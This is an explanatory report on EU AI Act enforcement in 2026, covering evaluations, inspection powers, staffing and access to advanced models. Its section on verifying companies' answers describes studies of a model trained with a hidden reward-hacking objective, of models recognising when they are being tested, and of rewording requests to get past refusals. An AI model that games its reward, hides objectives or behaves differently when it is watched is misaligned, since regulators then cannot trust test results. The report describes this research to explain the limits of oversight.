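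### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It will normally choose them through an open call, from which it can build a standing list, but it can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management or staff that the expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best-qualified people, since a specialist in testing advanced models may well have worked for one of the few companies that make them.

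CCIA Europe had complained that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to an expert. The final version lets them submit reasoned observations, but the Commission may end an appointment in response only if these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria. The association also worried that the same expert could test competing companies' models. The rules do not forbid this, but the Commission must take earlier appointments into account.

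The draft had a warmer reception outside industry. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed it as support for the EU's capacity to scrutinise models, but recommended seven improvements. Uuk was writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology.

### Could access to infrastructure mean a visit?

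The implementing regulation provides for access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" a model. The more natural reading is that officials or their experts get an account on the servers. The provision is the closest the regulation comes to a physical inspection, and the Commission might one day argue that it includes entering a data centre. But Article 92 of the Act provides for access to the model through technical means and tools. The Act gives no power to enter buildings, and an implementing regulation cannot add one because it can only fill in the details of the law it implements.

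An evaluation could still take place at a company's offices if the company wanted it to. A laboratory worried about sending its model's weights to the Commission might prefer to have the testers work in a secure room on its own site, and the Commission could agree to this when it sets the conditions of access. An observer might reasonably call this an on-site audit, but the testers would be there to test the model on agreed terms and would have no right to search other rooms or files.

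The implementing regulation has no rule on interviewing staff either. Two days before enforcement began, McNeil (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission "reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations". The article gives no legal basis for this. Officials can speak to engineers during a structured dialogue and demand written information under Article 91, but neither lets them summon a particular engineer and record the answers. The remark most likely referred to AI systems, for which the Office does have such a power during an inspection.

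### How EU law grants a power of entry

Article 92 is in the section of the Act on supervising model providers, which runs from Article 88 to Article 94. The headings in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* refer to enforcement, monitoring, alerts from the Scientific Panel, information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and companies' procedural rights, but not to inspections. The vaguest heading is Article 89's, "Monitoring Actions". It would be a weak basis for arguing that the Commission can visit a company, because EU legislators spell out a power of entry when they want the Commission to have one.

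Under EU competition law, the European Commission can carry out "dawn raids" on companies suspected of breaking the competition rules. The Commission's *Inspections* explains that Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 allows officials to enter the premises, examine and copy business records, seal rooms, and question staff. The Commission's *Inspection explanatory note* (2021) adds that the power to enter covers land and vehicles as well as buildings, and that officials must give the company a certified copy of the decision ordering the inspection.

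Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, gives officials much the same powers over very large platforms and search engines. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, also gives them a power relevant to AI, as they can require explanations of a company's IT systems, algorithms and data handling during an inspection. They can inspect the premises of certain other people and companies too. If a company resists, the member state must help the officials, if necessary by sending its police.

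The most telling comparison is with the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, to which legislators added a detailed inspection power in July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed text of the AI Omnibus, changes Articles 75, 76 and 77 and then skips to Article 95, leaving the whole section on model providers unchanged. Legislators could easily have added an inspection power to that section too, but they did not.

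Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to protect the physical infrastructure behind them. The AI Office can ask for plans, contracts and security reports, but it cannot insist on seeing the building, and locks, guards and server cages are difficult to check through an API. This gap is a reason for legislators to give the Office the power to enter premises, but it is not evidence that the Office already has that power.

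### The power to inspect AI systems

The new Article 75a gives the AI Office powers over the systems it supervises under the amended Article 75. These are mainly systems that companies build on their own models and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Member states pushed for these powers during the Omnibus negotiations. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the member states' text gave officials powers "comparable to those found in competition law".

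The final wording bears this out. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, officials carrying out an inspection can:

- enter the operator's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine books, data and other material, however the company stores them
- take copies
- ask staff for explanations and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

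The AI Office must tell the national market surveillance authority before it inspects. It must also tell the company what the inspection is about, but only when conducting it, so Article 75a does not entitle the company to advance warning. The Office does not have to open a formal investigation first. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before opening one, but it can use its other powers earlier, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can also order a company to preserve documents, which would be sensible before a visit the company might expect.

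A company that refuses entry can expect the national authority to help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a court's permission for an inspection, and the AI Office must then apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious it is. So although the Office can inspect without having opened an investigation, the court might refuse a request based on no particular suspicion. But the judge cannot decide that the inspection is unnecessary or demand the Office's case file, and only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful.

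The Office can appoint outside experts and auditors instead of sending its own staff, or it can ask a national authority to inspect the company on its behalf under national law. Because the Office has few staff in Brussels, this may be the most practical way to inspect a company in another country.

### Was the inspection power ready to use?

The AI Office had the power to carry out on-site inspections by September 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) lists them among the powers in the AI Omnibus, which was already in force when enforcement began in August.

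Inspections required no further legislation. Article 75d lets the Commission adopt an implementing act on access to its case file, and Article 75c leaves the details of limitation periods to the same act. Those rules would matter to a company defending itself against a fine, but nothing in Article 75a requires them to be in place before an inspection. The implementing regulation of 20 July is a separate measure, based on Articles 92 and 101, and applies only to models.

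So the AI Office could lawfully have visited a company in early September. Mistral, for example, has its headquarters in Paris and offers a chatbot that runs on its own models. The Office could have gone there to check whether the chatbot complied with the transparency rules or involved a banned practice. A visit would have made more sense for a suspected banned practice, such as a design meant to manipulate users, because the best evidence might be in the company's internal messages. The Office would have had little need to visit to check transparency, since anyone can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as a machine.

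An inspection of an AI system must serve the Office's tasks in supervising systems, and officials can question staff only about its stated subject and purpose. If they arrived to check the labelling of a chatbot and spent the day asking how the company protects its model's weights, the company would have good grounds to go to court. Officials could still come across information about the model while checking the chatbot, especially at a company like Mistral, which makes both and may have the same engineers working on them. Article 75a restricts the use of what officials collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", which on its face includes the Act's rules on models. It is less clear whether the Office could use a document about the model that officials found during a genuine check of the chatbot, and no court has yet had to decide such a case.

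The Commission can enter a company's premises under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act when the AI is part of a very large platform, such as an assistant built into a social network. According to a recital to the Omnibus, the Commission is to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The same recital makes the platform's existing risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for assessing its AI, so an inspection under the AI Act is unlikely to come first.

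### Companies outside the EU

Although the Act covers foreign providers, Article 75a allows entry only to premises "located in the Union". AI Office officials therefore have no right to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou. They could visit if the company invited them, though they might also need the host government's consent. If the company then changed its mind, no European court or police force could help them.

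Many foreign companies have an office in the EU, and the AI Office could try to inspect that instead. It might find only sales staff and lawyers there, but the limit in Article 75a applies to premises, not data, and officials can examine material regardless of the medium it is stored on. If an employee in Dublin can open the relevant files from a laptop, the inspectors could ask to see them even though the server is in Virginia. The company might object that the office belongs to a subsidiary and not to the provider, and the success of that objection would depend on which company in the group formally provides the system.

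Rented servers cause a similar difficulty inside the EU. Article 75a covers the premises "of the operator concerned", whereas Article 69 of the Digital Services Act also covers those of certain third parties. An AI company that runs its chatbot in a cloud company's data centre could argue that the data centre is not its premises. The AI Office could still order the AI company to provide access to the system, and officials would usually learn more from that than from looking at the machines.

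Distance matters much less when the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, because testers in Brussels can use an API or examine source code wherever the company keeps its servers. The provider or its representative must supply what the Commission requests, and Article 54 requires most non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. If a foreign company refuses, the Commission cannot seize the model, but it can fine the company and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU.

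The inspection power is therefore strongest against European companies, while most of the leading laboratories are American or Chinese. Officials would probably learn far more from remote access to those laboratories' models than from entering a European branch office.

| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Articles 91 to 93 | Articles 75 and 75a |
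| Demand information | Yes, and the company must answer | Yes, but the company must answer only a formal decision |
| Examine the product | Yes, through APIs, source code, weights or hosting infrastructure | Yes, by ordering access and explanations |
| Appoint outside experts | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | No express power | Yes, the operator's premises in the EU |
| Copy or seal records on site | No express power | Yes |
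| Question staff in person | Only if they agree | Yes, during an inspection |
| Call on police if a company resists entry | No express power | Yes, through the national authority |
| Act when the company is outside the EU | Yes, by remote access | Yes, by remote access, but with no right of entry |

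## When can national authorities inspect a company on site?

A national authority can inspect a company on site without warning if national law gives it that power and it supervises an AI system that the company makes or uses. The visit must be proportionate to the suspected breach. These powers apply to ordinary employers and shops as well as AI developers. In September 2026, several member states had still not chosen an authority to use them.

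### Powers borrowed from product safety law

National authorities' inspections under the AI Act are governed by Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law under which officials check products such as toys and machines, because the Act has no separate inspection code for them. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, extends every reference to a "product" in that regulation to include AI systems, and every reference to an "economic operator" to include all operators within the AI Act's scope.

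The second change greatly widens the range of companies that officials can visit. Product safety law mostly covers companies that make, import or sell things, so a firm that buys a kettle for its office is just a customer. The AI Act also imposes duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. A firm that buys AI software to monitor its staff is therefore an economic operator, and inspectors can come to its offices.

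Article 14 of the product regulation lists the powers authorities must have. The text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, includes "unannounced on-site inspections" and entry to any premises, land or vehicle the company uses for business. Officials can demand documents and data wherever the company stores them. They can also buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. They can open an investigation on their own initiative, without waiting for a complaint.

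This power of entry is wider than the AI Office's in one respect, because Article 75a covers the premises of the operator, while Article 14 covers premises that the operator uses, which arguably include a server room rented from a cloud company. It is narrower in others, since Article 14 does not mention sealing rooms or questioning individual employees. But Article 14 lists only minimum powers, and a member state can give its officials more.

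Article 14 requires member states to give their authorities inspection powers, but does not itself authorise anyone to enter a building. Each state can let the authority act alone, make it work through another public body, or require a court's approval. The procedure for entering an office may therefore differ between Copenhagen and Munich. If a country has not appointed an authority for AI systems, no national official there has the job of inspecting them under the Act.

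Officials must also choose targets by risk, taking into account a company's record, complaints and press reports. Under the regulation, they should check documents and make physical checks "where appropriate".

An authority can use evidence its counterpart in another member state has gathered, for example during a visit, without further formalities. If it cannot obtain information abroad itself, it can ask the authority there, which must within 30 days supply whatever it considers relevant.

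### Inspecting from a desk

Article 74 of the AI Act lets authorities use two of these powers remotely: making on-site inspections, and obtaining and examining samples. Remote inspection makes sense for software, because an official could watch a company demonstrate its system over a video link or log in to a test account. A regulator could then truthfully report that it had used its power of on-site inspection without visiting the company, which is another reason to be careful with reports of "on-site audits".

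For high-risk systems, Article 74 also gives authorities access to the provider's documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test the system. An authority can obtain the source code only if it gives reasons and needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted the checks possible with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

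If an authority suspected that the recruitment firm's CV-ranking tool marks down women, it would first look at the training data and submit pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. If the women's CVs consistently ranked lower, the authority would have strong evidence without reading the code. It could ask for the code only if such checks were inconclusive.

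In autumn 2026 no authority could meet the first condition for source code, because the high-risk requirements did not yet apply. An authority investigating a banned practice would have to rely on the product regulation, which covers "embedded software" where officials need it to assess compliance. That term fits the software in a talking doll better than a service running in a data centre, so a company might dispute that it covers such a service. Often the dispute would not matter much, because the bans mostly concern what a system does and what people use it for, and officials can learn a lot about both from manuals, settings and the screens managers see.

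### Inspecting tests on real people

Authorities have a separate inspection power over real-world tests, in which a company tries out a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market. Article 60 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the original text of the law, requires the company to submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

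Member states must let their authorities inspect these tests unannounced, remotely or on site. If the recruitment firm tried its tool on people applying for real jobs, inspectors could check that the applicants had agreed to take part and that a recruiter could overrule the ranking. Under Article 76, an authority can suspend the test, end it or order changes if it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to think the company is breaking the conditions.

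These inspections should be among the easiest to plan, since the authority already has a description of the test and its dates. But few companies had much reason to apply to run a test in autumn 2026, because they could usually sell the same system without meeting the high-risk requirements while those were postponed.

### Audits by certifiers

The AI Act also provides for on-site audits by notified bodies, which are separate from a regulator's investigation. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private testing companies, that a member state has approved to certify products. The provider chooses one and applies to it for a certificate.

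Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. If it approves them, it returns for periodic audits to check that the provider still follows its own procedures, and it can run extra tests on the AI system during these visits. The provider must let the notified body into the premises where the system is designed, developed and tested.

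Most providers of the sensitive systems listed in Annex III will never need such an audit. Of these systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can require a notified body, and their providers can generally avoid one by fully applying the official technical standards, once those exist. Providers of tools for hiring, credit scoring or exam marking assess their own systems. AI in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, goes through that product's certification process, which often involves a notified body.

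| | Regulator's inspection | Certifier's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | Market surveillance authority | Notified body |
| Who sets it in motion | The authority, on its own initiative or after a complaint | The provider, by applying for a certificate |
| Which companies | Providers, deployers and other operators | Providers that need or hold a certificate |
| What it covers | Any rule that the authority enforces | The provider's quality management and the certified system |
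| Most serious direct result | A fine or removal of the system from the market | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| Required or possible in autumn 2026 | Possible for bans and transparency rules | Not yet required by the AI Act |

The market surveillance authority itself acts as the notified body in one case, when a biometric system that needs this kind of assessment is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. Otherwise, a certificate helps a company because the product regulation requires authorities to take "due account" of reports and certificates from accredited bodies, but authorities can still investigate and inspect the company.

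### What could inspectors check in autumn 2026?

National inspectors could check for banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules. As with the AI Office, the bans are the better reason for a visit, because outsiders cannot see practices such as a school using cameras to judge whether pupils are bored or an employer scoring its workers' moods.

Officials can check most, but not all, of the transparency rules without visiting a company. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the example of a shop whose cameras analyse customers' facial expressions to choose which advertisements to show them. The shop must put up a clear notice, and the obvious way to check for one is to visit. Using the same cameras to read the emotions of the shop's sales assistants would generally be banned. An inspector could check for both the notice and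 the banned use on one visit.

The rules that began to apply on 2 December cover sexual imagery and the marking of output by older generative systems. They give inspectors little extra reason to visit a company, since inspectors can test the output of a publicly available tool remotely.

### Which countries had an authority ready?

Member states should have appointed their authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline by a long way. According to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. The situation had improved by September, but some countries still had no authority and a larger number were waiting for final approval of their choice, as Brinsa reports.

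Germany and Ireland had their national rules in place only just before enforcement began. The Bundesnetzagentur received its powers on 29 July, and Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act came into operation on 31 July, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. The Irish government set up a new regulator, the AI Office of Ireland, which is separate from the Commission's AI Office. Paul Byrne is its first chief executive. Ireland also updated its list of market surveillance authorities with effect from 31 July, so the new office is not the only Irish body that carries out inspections.

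Italy and Finland acted earlier. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency a market surveillance authority, and Finland's law on supervising AI systems took effect at the start of 2026. An authority with a legal mandate may still have too few inspectors. If it has spent years checking radios or toys, it also needs staff who can work out what an AI system does from its settings and logs.

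Denmark shows how a country could be ready for one set of rules and not another. In February 2025 its digitalisation minister proposed to parliament a framework law for supervising the bans (Olsen, 2025, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*). The text on Retsinformation, the official Danish legal database, divides the bans among different bodies. The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) handles several, including those on manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The data protection authority handles crime prediction and biometric categorisation, and the courts' administration supervises the courts' own use of AI outside their judicial work.

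Yet *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish tabloid B.T., reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor and offered no way to file complaints. The article was about the new transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes. The most likely explanation is that Denmark had authorities for the bans but none yet for those rules.

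Denmark also provides the best evidence of national enforcement in September. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that month that the agency had completed its first checks on banned AI practices. The file name of the accompanying picture refers to checks in telemarketing, among other industries. The headline and summary show that at least one national authority was already checking companies, but they do not establish that officials entered a company's premises, because the word they use, *tilsyn*, covers any kind of supervision, from a letter to a visit.

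### Inspection plans and the AI Board

No national authority is known to have published a plan for on-site inspections under the AI Act. Such a plan would naturally appear in the market surveillance strategy that the product regulation requires every member state to draw up at least every four years. The strategy must set out the state's enforcement priorities and planned activities, and the state must publish a summary. The first strategies were due by 16 July 2022, so a country that finished its first on that date had to produce its next by July 2026, just before enforcement of the AI Act began.

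Denmark's data protection authority has the closest thing to a relevant plan. According to NJORD Law's *The Danish Data Protection Agency Steps Up Supervision of Employee Monitoring*, the authority chose new technologies for monitoring and control as a focus for 2026, including AI-based tools that employers use to watch their staff. The plan is based on data protection law, so a company visit under it would not be an AI Act inspection, even though the official may well come across an AI system that breaks the Act.

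The European AI Board could make national plans more consistent. It is only an advisory body, but national authorities work together in its subgroups, according to the European Commission. The agenda for its meeting on 17 September covered enforcement priorities, market surveillance, recent AI incidents, conformity assessment before products reach the market and the new transparency duties, Brinsa reports. The Board met again on 18 November.

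The Board cannot order an inspection, and no published result of the September meeting commits any country to one. Under Article 74, national authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations without the Board, for categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. The AI Office helps coordinate them. Until the high-risk rules apply, these investigations are more useful for preparation than for punishment.

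### An example: from complaint to decision

In a hypothetical case, a Danish telemarketing company with 200 employees buys software that listens to its sales calls and scores each employee's enthusiasm and frustration live, based on tone of voice. Managers see the scores on a dashboard. One employee complains to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen.

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the relevant authority. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to visit the company. It first has to decide whether the complaint describes a banned practice. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from the Danish authority Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, bases this decision for emotion recognition on whether the system infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or facial expression, and whether anyone uses it in a workplace or school. Joy, sorrow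 and embarrassment count as emotions, while physical states such as tiredness and pain do not.

On these facts the software looks illegal, but small differences in design could change that. Software that measured only how loudly employees spoke, and drew no conclusion about their feelings, would be allowed, as would software that detected tiredness. A tool that judged mood from written transcripts alone would probably fall outside the ban too, because the words someone chooses are not normally biometric data. So officials need to know how the product works, and the employee who complained may not be able to tell them.

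The agency could start remotely by reading the developer's brochures, buying a subscription under a false identity and playing recorded voices to the software. If the product returned a frustration score, the agency would know that the software has this feature, but not whether this employer had switched it on. It could ask the employer in writing, but the employer might turn the feature off before replying, which is a good reason for an unannounced visit.

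A draft of the law published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget, allowed independent experts to accompany officials and required the police to help if necessary. At the call centre, the inspectors would want to see the dashboard before anyone could change it. They would copy the settings and the logs showing when managers had looked at the scores. The contract and training slides would help show what the company thought it was buying, and messages between managers could show whether the scores had affected anyone's bonus.

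The company might say that it uses the software to protect employees from stress. The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes, but in its leaflet the agency interprets this as covering only systems that are used solely for those purposes and contribute substantially to people's life or health. A manager's message telling a "low-enthusiasm" employee to sell harder would be very hard to reconcile with those conditions. If the inspectors found that only an occupational doctor could see the scores, the company would have a better argument, but it would still have to show a substantial health benefit.

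Before making a decision, the agency must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is urgent, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The decision must state its exact grounds and how the company can appeal. Here the agency would probably order the company to stop scoring emotions, and would then have to check that it had stopped, perhaps with a second visit.

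The agency could also seek a fine. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 uses the lower figure instead. If the call centre had a turnover of €30 million, its maximum fine would be €2.1 million. The Danish draft also allowed the agency to publish its decisions on banned practices, which might worry a company with well-known clients more than the fine.

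The developer could also face penalties, because the ban covers selling a system for this purpose. If the developer were based in Germany, the Danish agency could pass its evidence to the German authorities, who could use it without repeating the visit. But if the developer had built the software on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would handle the case against it.

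## Can the AI Office tell whether the answers are true?

The AI Office can catch many false answers, because a false statement about paperwork often contradicts the company's other records. It can confirm only some of the true answers, because confirming that a model is safe takes skilled testers with deep access to it. The unit that would do this work had only about 40 people when the August letters went out.

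### What can each kind of check confirm?

Suppose a laboratory tells the AI Office that before releasing its newest model it tested whether the model would help with biological weapons, that the model scored well and refuses such requests, and that guards and locks protect the servers holding the model's weights. No single check can verify all of these claims.

| Check | A claim it can confirm | A claim it cannot confirm |
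|---|---|---|
| Documents | The company tested the model before releasing it | The tests were good enough to find the danger |
| Public interface | The model refuses a particular set of dangerous requests | No wording gets past the refusals |
| Weights and internal records | The model really gets the safety scores that the company reported | The model has no hidden tendencies |
| Presence on site | Guards and locks protect the servers on the day of the visit | Nobody has copied the weights |

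Documents are good evidence of what a company did and when. A dated test report, the testers' contract and the email approving the release would together make it hard to doubt that the tests came before the release, because the company would have to forge several consistent records to fake that order. But the tests could still have been poor. The testers might have asked only blunt questions that any model would refuse, or stopped after two days because the launch date was fixed.

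Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office cannot see decisions of this kind. Laboratories largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible and leave companies free to make them. The taxonomy would help officials compare two laboratories' answers, but they would still have to find out whether either was true.

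With a public interface, officials can test the model's behaviour instead of relying on the company's description. One failure disproves a claim that the model always refuses, but a run of refusals only limits how often it is likely to fail. If a model fails on a share p of dangerous requests, the chance that it refuses all of n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. So if the model refuses all of 3,000 requests, it probably fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind. This calculation assumes that requests are chosen at random, but people who want a weapon reword theirs until one works, and they may find a wording that officials did not test.

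Testers using a public interface also cannot see whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from a separate filter, which someone who stole the weights would not have to use. They cannot be sure the company has given them the same version its customers use.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need access to a model's internal workings, so that they can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model produces its answers and retrain it to see what it can still do. Most audits of advanced models at the time relied on black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. The paper also called for information about how the company built and tested the model. The Commission's July rules on evaluations now allow the AI Office to demand most of this.

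*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much the extra access can matter. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring used in its training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could use the model only through an API, did not.

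The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the researchers had planted an objective that left traces in the training data. A problem that arose by accident might not leave such traces. If the AI Office searched a model's weights and found nothing, that would be somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the model had no hidden problem.

A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Having the model's weights reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

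On a visit, officials could see whether guards check badges and whether the server cages lock. They could also ask an engineer questions that lawyers had not prepared answers for. They could not tell whether someone had copied the model's weights six months earlier. A company that expected the visit might also be unusually careful that day.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, according to Martino Lena. A permanent team would learn more because it could watch how a laboratory decides that it has tested enough. The AI Office has no express power to enter premises to check a model, so the proposal would depend largely on the companies' consent.

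### How many people does the AI Office have?

Stan's late July figure of 36 people is the staff of the unit that evaluates models. McNeil reported, also in late July, that the AI Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people", who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are most likely new posts for supervising AI systems, a different task from evaluating models.

When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, it estimated that the Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new responsibilities for AI systems. It planned to move 15 from other work and hire the remaining 38, the same number McNeil gives. Adding 36 and 38 therefore does not give the number of people who were evaluating models.

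Most of the new staff had probably not started when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract posts, with applications open until 8 September. The Commission expected to fill them during 2027 if the budget allowed. These are probably roughly the same posts as the 38, although the Commission may have filled some of the 38 earlier and advertised the 40 in addition. The advertisement is better evidence of when the new team would arrive than McNeil's article, which gives the impression that it was ready to start work.

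The advertisement covers two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts their combined staff at 71. The safety unit examines the most advanced models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a parliamentary answer in which Virkkunen said the unit has more than 40 people. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* summarises a New York Times report from late September that also gives a figure of about 40. The difference between 36 and 40 may reflect the date or who counts as staff, and it matters little in practice.

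| Number of people | What it most likely counts | In post in August 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 36 to just over 40 | The AI safety unit | Yes |
| 71 | The safety and compliance units together | Yes |
| More than 140 | The whole AI Office | Yes |
| 38 | New posts for supervising AI systems | Probably not, or only some |
| About 40 | Contract posts advertised for the two units | No, planned for 2027 |

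The Office wrote to more than 30 companies, so the two units had a little over two people per company, and those people had other duties. In its advertisement, the Office sought specialists in protecting model weights, auditing security and testing models by attacking them. Such specialists could judge a laboratory's answers about theft much better than a general lawyer could.

### A larger evaluator with fewer powers

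The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is much larger. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its initial funding was £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

The institute can also hire more easily. It can pay more than the normal civil service rate, and for many technical jobs it can recruit people of nearly any nationality. The AI Office must find EU citizens who will accept fixed pay scales and live in Brussels. Its hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Transformer found that at least two of the Office's staff left for the British institute in 2025.

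*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, but says it has no legal power to make companies share those models and relies on their goodwill. The AI Office has had such a power since August but has fewer people to use it. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in size, because the institute has no equivalent law to enforce and can devote more of its staff to research and testing.

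### Advisers and outside experts

The AI Office was slow to fill its senior scientific posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the post was still empty the following May, despite dozens of applications. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that it was still vacant in December 2025, when the safety unit finally got a permanent head.

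By the start of enforcement, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser. According to the Commission, his research covers the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. That background suits the Office's problem well, since verification is the study of how to show that a system does what its designers intended. He can improve the design of the Office's tests, but other people will have to run most of them.

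The 60 members of the Scientific Panel could provide some of that help. They serve two-year terms, and their work includes systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). But they are independent advisers, not additional staff, and the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

Hiring contractors would be the obvious way to add testers for a particular case, but qualified ones are hard to find. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the Office's own unit, and conflict-of-interest rules shrink it further. Even with contractors, the Office needs enough expertise of its own to set the task and notice a weak result.

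### The dispute over access to Mythos

Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask for access to advanced models, and its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI that spring show what these requests achieved. In April, Anthropic presented Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It at first gave access only to vetted institutions, in a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

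The AI Office held talks with Anthropic but got no access to its model. In early May, the company also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model with similar abilities in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister leading its discussions, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

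Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, told members of the Parliament on 6 May that its analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos. The Office had no access to the model, so it presumably relied on what Anthropic had published or told it. That was enough to recognise a powerful model, but the Office could not run its own tests to check Anthropic's results.

Anthropic changed course at the end of May and offered ENISA access to Mythos. The agency was to be the first EU body to use the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure.

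The US government then barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the latest version, and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved US organisations. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

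About three months after Anthropic's offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (also covered in MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). The agency could use the model only for defensive work and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider quoted by Techzine, the British institute did not get 5.1 either, though it was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. It is unclear what testing, if any, followed OpenAI's offer to the Commission.

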